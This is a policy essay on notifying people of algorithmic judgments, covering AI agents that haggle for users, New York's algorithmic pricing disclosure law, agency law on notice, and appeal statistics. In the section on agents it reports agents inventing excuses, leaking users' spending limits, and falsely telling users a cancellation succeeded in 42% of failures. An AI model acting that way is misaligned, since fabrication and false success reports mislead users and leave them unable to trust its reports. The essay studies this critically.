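Neither Dana nor the owner knows that she paid $50 extra because of her lease. The owner might not approve, but he is the judging party because the agent made the judgment for his business. If the agent had instead inferred that people in a hurry return vans dirty, it might have replied that no vans were left. Dana would then have believed that falsehood and not learned of the judgment.

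The inference concerns an identifiable customer, predicts how she will behave and affects her price. It is debatable whether $50 is enough to make the judgment consequential, but a refusal that leaves her without a van two days before she has to move out is surely consequential.

The inference was also true, so Dana has nothing to correct. But if she were notified, she could try a third company or tell her agent not to disclose her deadlines.

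### When people's agents got them worse deals

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods.

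Haiku, the smaller model, got people worse deals than Opus. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

People didn't seem to notice. Before they learned which run was real or how the runs differed, they rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be due to chance.

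With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. The traders were also colleagues, and the goods were cheap and sometimes had no clear price, as with 19 used ping-pong balls. More importantly, the gap came from bargaining skill, not from judgments about anyone. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Dana wouldn't notice a bad price, but not that sellers' agents will look for signs of hurry.

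Agents may readily give away information about their users, or make it up. One participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It advertised for a bike as the cowboy's last hope and disclosed that it could spend up to $100, which few people would do when haggling. Another agent excused a slow reply by inventing a recent move to a new home. If Dana's agent invented a deadline, the hire company could charge her more in the false belief that she was in a hurry, and she would then have a mistake to correct.

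Telling her agent to bargain hard might not help either. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave such instructions. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which both the instructions and the users' demographics made a difference.

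Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, simulated a larger market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. An agent with this habit would have taken the $230 without asking anyone else. But the customers were fictional, so the simulation can't show whether real people would have noticed.

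*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measured how much personal information 17 open-weight models gave away in scripted bookings, including applications for flats. Each agent had a profile of 12 personal details and instructions to share only what the service needed. When the booking form included two extra "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, agents sent an unnecessary detail in 58% of bookings, up from 2.4%. Liu turned off the reasoning mode of models that had one and didn't test the leading closed models, which may be more careful. Still, a hire company that wanted to know about Dana's lease could probably find out by adding an optional box marked "reason for hire".

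### New York's one-sentence notice

A personalised price is based on a judgment about the customer. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) describes algorithms that charge people according to their "perceived willingness to pay", as happened to Dana. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that public evidence of how often companies do this is limited. New York's city council has cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

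Since 10 November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required sellers to put this sentence beside such prices: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A*, 2025). Personal data means anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, so Dana's deadline should count. The Act exempts insurers, many financial firms, discounts on existing subscriptions, and ride companies that use location only to calculate the length of a trip. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and she must first send the seller a letter giving it time to comply. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

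In New York, Dana's quote would therefore need the sentence. It is a very limited judgment notice. It concerns this price and this customer, but leaves out which data the seller used, what the seller inferred and whether the price went up or down. A shopper who gets 10% off for her loyalty would see the same words as Dana. If the hire company's agent had declined to deal with Dana, she wouldn't see the sentence at all, because there would be no price to attach it to.

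The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) called the sentence a "misleading and ominous warning" about a practice that helps customers save money, and argued that forcing shops to display it violated their freedom of speech. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case that October. Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* explains that he applied a fairly lenient test, which requires compulsory commercial disclosures to be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest, and not too burdensome. He called the sentence "plainly factual" in the extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

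The retailers appealed, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) disputes that the sentence is purely factual or uncontroversial. The retailers are right that a true sentence can mislead. If most personalised prices are discounts, a shopper who takes the sentence as a warning may leave for a shop that charges more. But the Act doesn't stop a shop from clearing up the confusion by adding a comparison such as "this is $20 below our usual price", though a shop that had raised the price would be less willing to add one.

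New York may soon replace the sentence with a ban. In June 2026, state lawmakers passed the One Fair Price Act, which would forbid prices based on personal data but still allow loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as teachers (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). She was still deciding on 19 November (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The state's Business Council says the wording would also stop companies from offering certain personal discounts, but the attorney general's office disputes this. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have already enacted broad laws on such pricing this year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

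A ban would protect Dana even if neither she nor her agent read anything, but it may be harder to defend in court. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a New York law on software that recommends rents. She held that the recommendations were commercial speech, so a law restricting them had to pass a stricter test than the one Rakoff applied to the sentence. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, thinks her reasoning could also threaten the One Fair Price Act, though the judge called the case a "close call". A ban would also be hard to enforce against the hire company, because nobody there wrote a rule about customers in a hurry and the $230 came out of a conversation between two agents.

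The sentence may be more useful to Dana's agent than to Dana. The agent could ask for a second quote in a new session without mentioning the deadline, then compare the prices. If the second quote were $180, Dana would know how much mentioning the deadline had cost her. A San Francisco reporter did something similar by hand in 2025 and found that hotel sites charged less for the same New York rooms when his browser appeared to be in Phoenix. Few shoppers would bother to do this, but an agent could do it for every purchase.

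### Has Dana been told?

The Act requires the sentence to appear in the same medium as the price and to be easy for the average consumer to see and understand. If the price reaches Dana's agent as data, the sentence presumably does too, and whether Dana sees it depends on the agent.

When both agents are human, it is settled law that telling someone's agent generally counts as telling the person, provided the agent has, or appears to have, authority to receive such messages. What an agent knows about the matters she handles usually counts as her principal's knowledge too. If a tenant tells the managing agent that the boiler is broken, the landlord can't later claim he didn't know, even if the agent forgot to tell him. He chose the agent and can instruct her, whereas the tenant can't see what they tell each other. Without this rule, people could also avoid unwelcome news by hiring someone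 else to receive it. The main exception is that telling an agent doesn't count if the sender knows she is working against her principal.

American agency law treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent, so these rules don't apply directly to Dana's assistant, but the rules on electronic messages lead to a similar result. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state except New York has adopted, someone who has agreed to deal electronically receives a message once it enters a system they use for such messages, in a form the system can process. The message counts as received even if no human knows it has arrived. But a statute that requires notice "to the consumer" may demand more than receipt, and it isn't settled whether delivery to her software is enough.

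Suppose Dana's agent collects quotes from 60 sellers a week and 50 of them attach New York's sentence, for a total of 2,600 identical notices a year. Dana would be better off if the agent reported none of them. But one week the agent also receives notice that a hire company has flagged her as a customer who damages vans, has shared the flag with other companies, and will give her 60 days to object. If the agent doesn't report this notice either, and the law treats Dana as having read it, she loses her chance to object without knowing she had one.

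The hire company could fairly say that it sent the notice to the address Dana gave it. If receipt by her agent didn't count, she could tell the agent to discard all notices and then object whenever it suited her. This is a good argument for ordinary terms such as a cancellation fee, because the company needs to know what the customer has agreed to. It is much weaker for the flag, because that notice is meant to prompt Dana to share something only she knows, such as that she has never hired a van before, and an agent that files the notice without telling her can't supply it.

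The traditional rule also assumes that agents usually pass on what matters. Liu's experiments give some reason to doubt this. In a separate set of tests, platforms obstructed agents that were trying to cancel something for their user. The agents failed 440 times, and in 184 of those cases (42%) they told the user they had succeeded. None of these tests involved notices, and the models were not the best available. But if an agent can't be trusted to report that it failed to cancel a subscription, it is risky to assume it will report a flag.

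One compromise would be to count notice to an agent as notice to its user for ordinary terms, but to start the time limit for disputing a judgment only when the agent confirms that it has shown her the notice or the company writes to her directly. A company that put the notice where agents tend not to look couldn't rely on it, much as a sender can't rely on notice given to a disloyal human agent. If the agent's confirmation was false, the agent's maker should be liable, because it is the only party that can fix the fault. A user who had chosen to switch notices off would have to accept the consequences.

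### A notice that software can sort

Frequent notices are more practical when agents can read them all and pass on only what matters. To decide what matters, an agent needs more information than the sentence New York requires, which is the same for a loyalty discount and a $50 surcharge. A fuller notice about Dana's van might contain the following.

| Field | Example | Where the information could come from |
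|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Example Van Hire's booking agent, built by a named vendor | An identifier on the agent's messages |
| On whose behalf | Example Van Hire | The same identifier |
| Whom it concerns | The customer in request 4471 | The request from Dana's agent |
| Type of judgment | Prediction: unlikely to compare prices | The seller's records, if they show it |
| Effect | Price $50 above usual | The seller's price list |
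| Data source | A message from the customer's agent | The seller's log |
| Storage and sharing | Kept for 30 days, not shared | The seller's settings |
| Reference number | 4471-B | The seller's log |
| Route to dispute | An address that a person answers, and a deadline | The seller |

The type of judgment should come from a short fixed list, such as prediction, ranking, fraud flag or identity match. Dana could then tell her agent to report every refusal, every identity match and anything the seller shares with others, and to keep the rest in a file. Identity matches should take priority because the person named can usually confirm or correct them immediately.

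The hire company may not know what to enter under "type of judgment". Its log would show that Dana's agent mentioned the deadline and that its own agent then quoted $230, but not necessarily why. The reason a language model gives for its output isn't always the real one. The company could rerun the request several times without the deadline and see whether the price falls. The CJEU suggested the same kind of explanation for credit scores.

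Companies might also fill in the fields dishonestly, as happened with an earlier machine-readable notice. In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium approved P3P, a format for websites to describe their privacy practices to browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer then blocked certain cookies from sites without a suitable description. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked about 33,000 sites that used the short version of the format and found errors in about a third of them. Many sites had copied wording that got their cookies past the block, whether or not it was true. Browsers couldn't verify the descriptions, and hardly anyone punished the false ones. A judgment notice would need a digital signature, so that the seller couldn't later disown it, and a penalty for lying.

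*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes some of the infrastructure that such notices could use. Agents would carry identifiers, for example in the header of each request they send to a service. An identifier could show only that some agent was involved, or it could point to a particular one. It could also come with an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. The paper also proposes activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out what went wrong. These tools would fill in the rows on who judged and for whom, and a log could support the data source and reference number. But the proposal is aimed mostly at regulators and the companies that run agents or deal with them, and it gives someone like Dana no way to dispute a judgment.

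The protocols that companies have since published mainly cover how agents connect and pay. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, an agent publishes a card that gives its name and provider, what it can do and how to reach it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, adds signed records of what the user authorised and what the agent agreed to buy. With these records, the hire company could prove that Dana's agent had permission to spend up to $300 and accepted a price of $230. As first published, neither protocol had a standard field for a seller's conclusions about a buyer, although someone could add one through an Agent2Agent extension.

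### What the records give away

Any record that helps Dana find out about a judgment can also reveal information about her to others. Chan and colleagues warned that if agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. An agent card that lists the agent's goals could include "hire a van before Sunday", which would give the hire company the fact it used to raise her price. If the agent's identifier were permanent, sellers could also use it to share information about her. Her agent couldn't test prices anonymously, because the company would recognise it the second time.

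A different number for each transaction would avoid most of this, if only the agent's provider could link the numbers to Dana. The hire company would still know that an accountable business vouched for the agent. This doesn't work for people who run an open model on their own computers, since they have no provider to vouch for them or to keep the record that links the numbers to them.

Deciding how long to keep logs raises a similar problem. Some harms take months to appear, so Chan and colleagues thought certain logs might have to outlast the agents they describe, but privacy is a reason to delete them quickly. They noted that even one of Google's "no-logging" options kept records for 72 hours. If Dana didn't suspect the price until a week later, a log kept for only 72 hours would be gone.

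Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 faced the same conflict. They saw logging as both necessary for accountability and potentially a form of surveillance, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026). Their suggestions include layered audit trails that give different people different access, and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. As a test, they propose asking whether everyone involved can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

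For the van, Dana would be entitled to see the quote, the usual price and the message that changed the quote. A regulator with good reason could compare her quote with other customers' quotes. The hire company could see what her agent had sent, but not her private instructions to it. If the company could see those instructions, disputing a $50 surcharge would reveal that she had been willing to pay another $70.

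## What notice does to errors, behaviour and oversight

If someone tells Dana about the eviction, she can probably clear it up with one document. Most people whom a system misjudges have a harder time. They have to receive the notice, understand it, decide that a challenge is worth the trouble and persuade someone to change the result. Many don't complete all these steps, and figures from employment checks, health insurance and social media show roughly where they stop.

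### From 10,000 mistakes to 270 corrections

A simple model treats these steps as links in a chain:

*corrected errors = wrongful judgments × share notified × share of those who understand × share of those who contest × share of those who win*

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people, and employers notify 90% of them (9,000). Half of those notified understand the notice well enough to see that something is wrong (4,500). One in ten of the people who see this contests the rejection (450), and 60% of those who contest it win (270). Notice therefore leads to corrections for 2.7% of the people wrongly rejected.

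| Link | Share now | Corrections if the share rises by 10 points | Corrections if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 90% | 300 | 300 |
| Understand | 50% | 324 | 540 |
| Contest | 10% | 540 | 2,700 |
| Win | 60% | 315 | 450 |

Contesting matters most here because the share of people who do it is the lowest of any stage and has the most room to grow. If everyone understood the notice but still only one in ten contested, the total would be only 540, even though slightly more people are lost at the understanding stage (4,500) than at the contesting stage (4,050). Perfect delivery alone would add only 30.

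The links also affect one another. People with the strongest cases are probably the first to contest, so if the share who contest rose to 30% and the additional people won only 40% of the time, the total would be 630, not 810. A clearer notice might help more people understand it and also lead more people to contest. The model also leaves out people who use a notice without disputing anything, such as an applicant who corrects a record before applying for her next job.

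### Notices that never arrive

The 90% figure may be too high when the party making the judgment has to deliver the notice. E-Verify, a US government system, compares new employees' details with Social Security and immigration records to check that they may legally work. Even a name change after a wedding can cause a mismatch. The employer must tell the worker privately and provide a written notice. The worker can then contest the mismatch with the government, and the employer can't fire them over it in the meantime.

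Westat, a research company, evaluated E-Verify for the government in 2009. About 42% of the workers with a mismatch said their employer hadn't told them. Some employers also broke the rules by running the check on applicants before hiring them, and could then hire someone else. If only 58% of people in the example heard about their rejection, the chain would correct 174 mistakes.

The E-Verify figure is old and depends on what workers remembered, but the incentives behind it are still common. An employer who tells a worker about a mismatch has to keep training someone who may have to leave. An employer who says nothing is unlikely to get caught, because the worker doesn't know there was a mismatch.

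Michigan's unemployment agency issued notices, but many people still didn't find out in time. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. The software checked for discrepancies between their claims and their employers' records. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as the Australian welfare system did with a year's income, so people who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have hidden their wages.

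The software sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. They had ten days to reply. The questionnaire asked whether they had deliberately given false information but didn't explain which information the agency doubted. If they didn't answer, the software could find them guilty of fraud, and they then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Many first learned of the fraud finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

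The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided by itself and found no fraud in 93% of them. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

The agency could have reported that it notified nearly everyone, but a useful measure would count only people who saw the notice while they could still respond. Even people who saw it in time would have struggled to answer the questionnaire if they had done nothing wrong. Most could have explained the mistake in a sentence if the agency had told them, "Your employer reported $4,000 for this quarter, and we have assumed that you earned it evenly over 13 weeks."

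### Few people appeal, and many of them win

US health insurance provides some of the best figures on people contesting decisions, because insurers must explain how to appeal when they deny a claim. The figures don't separate denials by software from denials by people.

Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance for older Americans, often require a patient to get approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests in June 2024 for admission to nursing facilities where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

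Out of 1,000 such denials, then, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of those appeals succeeded. The other 820 denials stood. If the insurers were wrong about those only half as often as about the appealed ones, about 390 people missed out on care they should have had, more than twice as many as the appeals helped.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports that patients appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials across all kinds of care that year, up from 7.5% in 2019. They won at least partly in 80.7% of these appeals.

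People who buy their own insurance on the federal marketplace appeal far less often. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%, and the insurers upheld their decision in 66% of these appeals.

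Some decisions not to appeal are sensible. These claims are for treatment the patient has already had, and a quarter of the reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Few people will spend an afternoon appealing a $40 bill. But many don't know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

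None of these reversal rates can be used directly in the chain as the share who win, because that share is the success rate of people the system misjudged. The insurers' figures cover everyone who appealed, including people whose denials were correct. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a missing document with the appeal.

The success rate may also depend on who reviews the case next. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of these programmes in which an outside reviewer automatically receives every denial the insurer upholds. The inspector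 general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review their denials closely when a patient first appeals, which may help explain the higher rate. This is plausible, but the programmes also differ in their patients and the care they cover. The new rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can tell from these figures whether more people contested their denials.

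The European Union's Digital Services Act gives social media users similar rights. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons and handle a complaint for free. In the first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, which includes partial reversals. Both figures rely on the platforms' own reports.

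The Commission doesn't say how many decisions the platforms made in total, so the share of users who complained is unknown. Outsiders can't easily work it out, because official counts can conflict. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds about 169 million decisions by Pinterest in one official source and 85 million in another.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from the year to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform provided no content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these users wanted a suspended account back. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but could review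 fewer than 150.

Its rulings don't bind the platforms, so a user can win and stay suspended. It also doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms comply. The calculation therefore also needs to include the share of wins that take effect. If half of the successful job applicants in the example received only an apology, the 270 corrections would fall to 135.

### How people behave when AI assesses them

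Notice given before an assessment can change how people present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior*, by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse (PNAS, 2025), reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who were told that an AI system would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions more, than people who were told that a human would.

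The researchers traced this to a common belief that AI gives the most weight to analytical traits. When they led participants to question that belief, the effect shrank. The belief may be wrong about a particular system, and acting on it can hurt both sides. A nursing applicant might not mention how well she calms frightened patients, and the hospital might then reject her or hire her for the wrong ward.

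A bare notice such as "we use AI to assess applicants" can lead applicants to hide qualities such as empathy, which is a reason to give them more detail. New York City's law requires employers to list the characteristics that a hiring tool assesses, and an applicant who reads that empathy is one of them has less reason to hide hers. She may exaggerate it instead, but applicants also do that with human interviewers.

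Notice makes some people more willing to apply for a job. In a field experiment, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci advertised a technology job and told applicants whether AI or a human would evaluate them. Women were less likely than men to complete their applications, but the gap was narrower when applicants were told that AI would evaluate them. A follow-up survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI. That expectation was based on AI's reputation, however, and might be wrong for software trained on biased hiring records.

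Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Recruiters interviewed some of them, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and a third group could choose. Of those with a choice, 78% picked the AI. Only about 5% of the applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer.

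Human recruiters judged all of these interviews, so the experiment shows how people feel about talking to AI, not about being scored by it. It does weaken one argument against notifying applicants, that they will leave when they hear AI is involved. Applicants in other fields may react differently, since someone applying to lead a research team has more alternatives than someone applying to a call centre.

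### A few disputes can expose a shared fault

A correction rate of 2.7% understates the value of notice when many mistakes have the same cause. Suppose a fault in one vendor's software causes 5,000 people to be wrongly rejected, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a clear complaint. That would produce five complaints on average and, if people decide independently, about an 88% chance of at least three. So few complaints would correct few cases individually, but three that match may be enough for an investigator to question the vendor, and a single repair could help all 5,000.

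Complaints can reveal a pattern of errors only if somebody sees them together. If five rejected applicants write to five employers that use the same vendor but haven't named it, their complaints will look unrelated. A notice is more useful if it names the system and gives a specific reason, because a regulator or journalist can then group the complaints by system and reason.

Lawyers at a University of Michigan law clinic kept hearing the same story from their unemployed clients. They took their concerns to federal officials in 2015, and other claimants sued that year. The state reviewed the 22,427 cases later. Each client could have shown that one accusation was false, but it took a group of them to show that the software was at fault.

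The nursing facility denials show that an investigator with everyone's records can learn much more than a single patient can. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. A patient who wins an appeal learns only that her own denial was overturned. HHS OIG could compare contractors, and it asked whether the insurers were training and supervising them properly. It wants the government to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the contractor's name.

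Reversals can also give a rough minimum for the number of errors a platform makes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) treats each decision that a platform reverses after a complaint as an error it has conceded. By that count, the EU's platforms have conceded almost 50 million errors. The true number should be higher, because outside bodies also disagree with many decisions that the platforms refused to change. However, the few people who use those bodies may not be typical.

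A platform could report fewer reversals by making complaints harder to file, so regulators also need the number of decisions and complaints. Platforms now report in a common format, which the European Commission says helps researchers and journalists compare them.

### Who contests, and what follows

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Individuals mostly acted after the system had harmed them. Advocacy groups supported them or took up harms that no single person could easily prove. Unions and employees sometimes objected before anything had gone wrong, and regulators joined in when their ordinary powers weren't enough.

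The organisations usually resisted. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions, but a court rejected this argument. Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Arkansas restored money to people after software cut their home care, but at first refused to audit or withdraw the system.

Four of the disputes ended within a year. In each, the harm was obvious, people could easily connect it to a decision by one organisation, and that organisation had an easy alternative. One dispute was over the British government's use of an algorithm to award school-leaving grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. In England, the algorithm lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. The government backed down four days after students received their results.

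Those students had almost every advantage in the chain. They all received their grades on the same day, could compare them with what their teachers expected, and knew hundreds of other people in the same position. Rejected job applicants usually have none of these advantages.

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, is at the other extreme. The state cut many people's budgets and sent letters that didn't properly explain why. When they asked about the formula used to set the budgets, the state called it a trade secret. Their lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union argued that people can't have a fair hearing if they don't know what they are disputing. They got access to the formula through this argument and learned that the state had discarded, because of data errors, about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build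 it.

A handful of people brought a challenge that exposed a fault affecting about 4,000. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the system. According to Pi and colleagues, it had still not fully replaced it in 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. They recommend that campaigners treat the period after a victory as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure.

The 43 cases come from news reports, research and the AI Incident Database, so they mostly involve disputes that attracted attention. They can't show how often people contest a judgment or how often they win. Someone who never learned about a judgment, or who gave up after one unanswered email, wouldn't appear in any of these sources.

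### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, attacked compulsory disclosure in general in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argued that it is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. Their reasoning can be put like this:

1. Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems fair, costs the government little and provokes little opposition.
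2. Each new disclosure competes for attention with all the existing ones.
3. Most people don't read disclosures, and many who do can't use them to make an unfamiliar decision.
4. Disclosure therefore rarely helps people much, but it lets lawmakers feel that they have dealt with the problem.

Use notices fit this description rather well. A line about AI on a careers page reaches thousands of people who can't do anything with it. An adverse action notice, by contrast, arrives when something has just gone wrong, and it can include a claim the person already knows to be true or false. Dana doesn't need to understand credit scoring to know that she was never evicted. But good timing is not enough, because marketplace customers had also just received bad news about their own claims, and they appealed only 0.3% of denials.

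Notice can also shift work from the organisation to the people it judges. If each of the 450 applicants who contest in the example spends three hours on it, they do 1,350 hours of unpaid work to correct 270 mistakes, or five hours per correction. The vendor might have prevented many of these mistakes by comparing dates of birth. People with the least time, confidence or English are the least likely to contest, so mistakes about them will more often go uncorrected.

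Colorado offers a test of this worry. Its 2024 law would have required many businesses to assess their systems for the risk of discrimination at least once a year. The law that replaced it keeps a version of its notices but drops the assessments, so it doesn't require businesses to look for faults before the people they judge do.

Suppose a fault that disadvantages older applicants causes 3,000 of the 10,000 wrongful rejections. A competent assessment could find the fault and prevent all 3,000. At the example's rates, individual notices would correct 81 of them, unless someone spotted the pattern. An older applicant may not suspect a pattern, since she sees only the reason for her own rejection, such as "limited recent training".

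For faults of this kind, then, Colorado made a bad trade, though it gave up less than it might seem. Businesses would have assessed their own systems and kept the results for the attorney general, so the public might never have seen them. The 2024 law also excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the assessments. The owner in Dana's case would probably never have had to do one, and an assessment for discrimination wouldn't have caught a mix-up between two women with the same name.

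Counting corrected errors also leaves out how notice helps people whose unfavourable decisions stand. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even an accurate system can lack legitimacy, meaning that the people under its power may not regard that power as rightful. He cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow. For decisions with serious consequences, he recommends short letters in plain language and a dependable way to have the decision reviewed.

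A rejected applicant might well prefer a notification letter to silence, even if it changes nothing. But polite letters could make an organisation that rejects every appeal seem fairer than it is. Regulators should therefore check what happens to appeals before giving an organisation credit for its letters.

### Audits and access to evidence

Audits find faults that affect groups, while notice mainly helps with mistakes about individuals. If 3,000 of the 10,000 wrongful rejections come from one fault and the other 7,000 from separate mistakes, an audit that finds the fault prevents 3,000. Notices then correct about 189 of the rest. The total is far more than notices would achieve alone, and nearly all of it comes from the audit. This assumes that the audit looks for the right fault and the vendor repairs it. New York City's audits cover only race and sex, and investigators found them for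 only 18 of 391 employers.

An audit also gives the rejected applicant little to use. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that she can't challenge her own rejection with a finding that a tool disadvantages some group by 3%. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person doesn't know the reason for the decision.
- She knows the reason but has no evidence to test it.
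- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She can appeal, but the reviewer has no clear standards.
- She wins, but nobody corrects the result.

A notice with reasons deals only with the first. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Among challengers with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome.

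This striking contrast can't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers take cases they expect to win, and judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these problems. The coding adds another. Challengers who could make specific, testable claims about the system counted as having partial access, and they are likely to do better anyway. A single researcher coded every case, and only 11 of the finished cases were in the group without access.

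Stewart's practical proposal doesn't depend on those numbers. People could test the system themselves with up to 50 changed versions of their own information. They would choose what to vary, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the organisation using the system chooses. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring tool with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters.

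A large vendor could build such a testing page, and the limit would make it hard to map the whole model. The property owner in Dana's case couldn't build one, but he could ask his assistant to rate her again with the eviction left out. A chatbot may give different ratings to the same application, so he would have to repeat the question a few times.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to define formally what evidence should be enough to overturn a decision. They judge each decision by the decision-maker's own aim, such as lending to people who will repay. They show that common explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions about how a model should behave, reveal at most that the model makes a mistake about someone similar to the person affected. If an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan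 would improve an applicant's chances, something is probably wrong with the model, but the decision to refuse her loan may still be correct.

They identify three better kinds of evidence. One is disagreement about a particular person between models that are equally accurate overall, which can arise because developers make many arbitrary choices when building them. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would reject a loan applicant and 30 would accept her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

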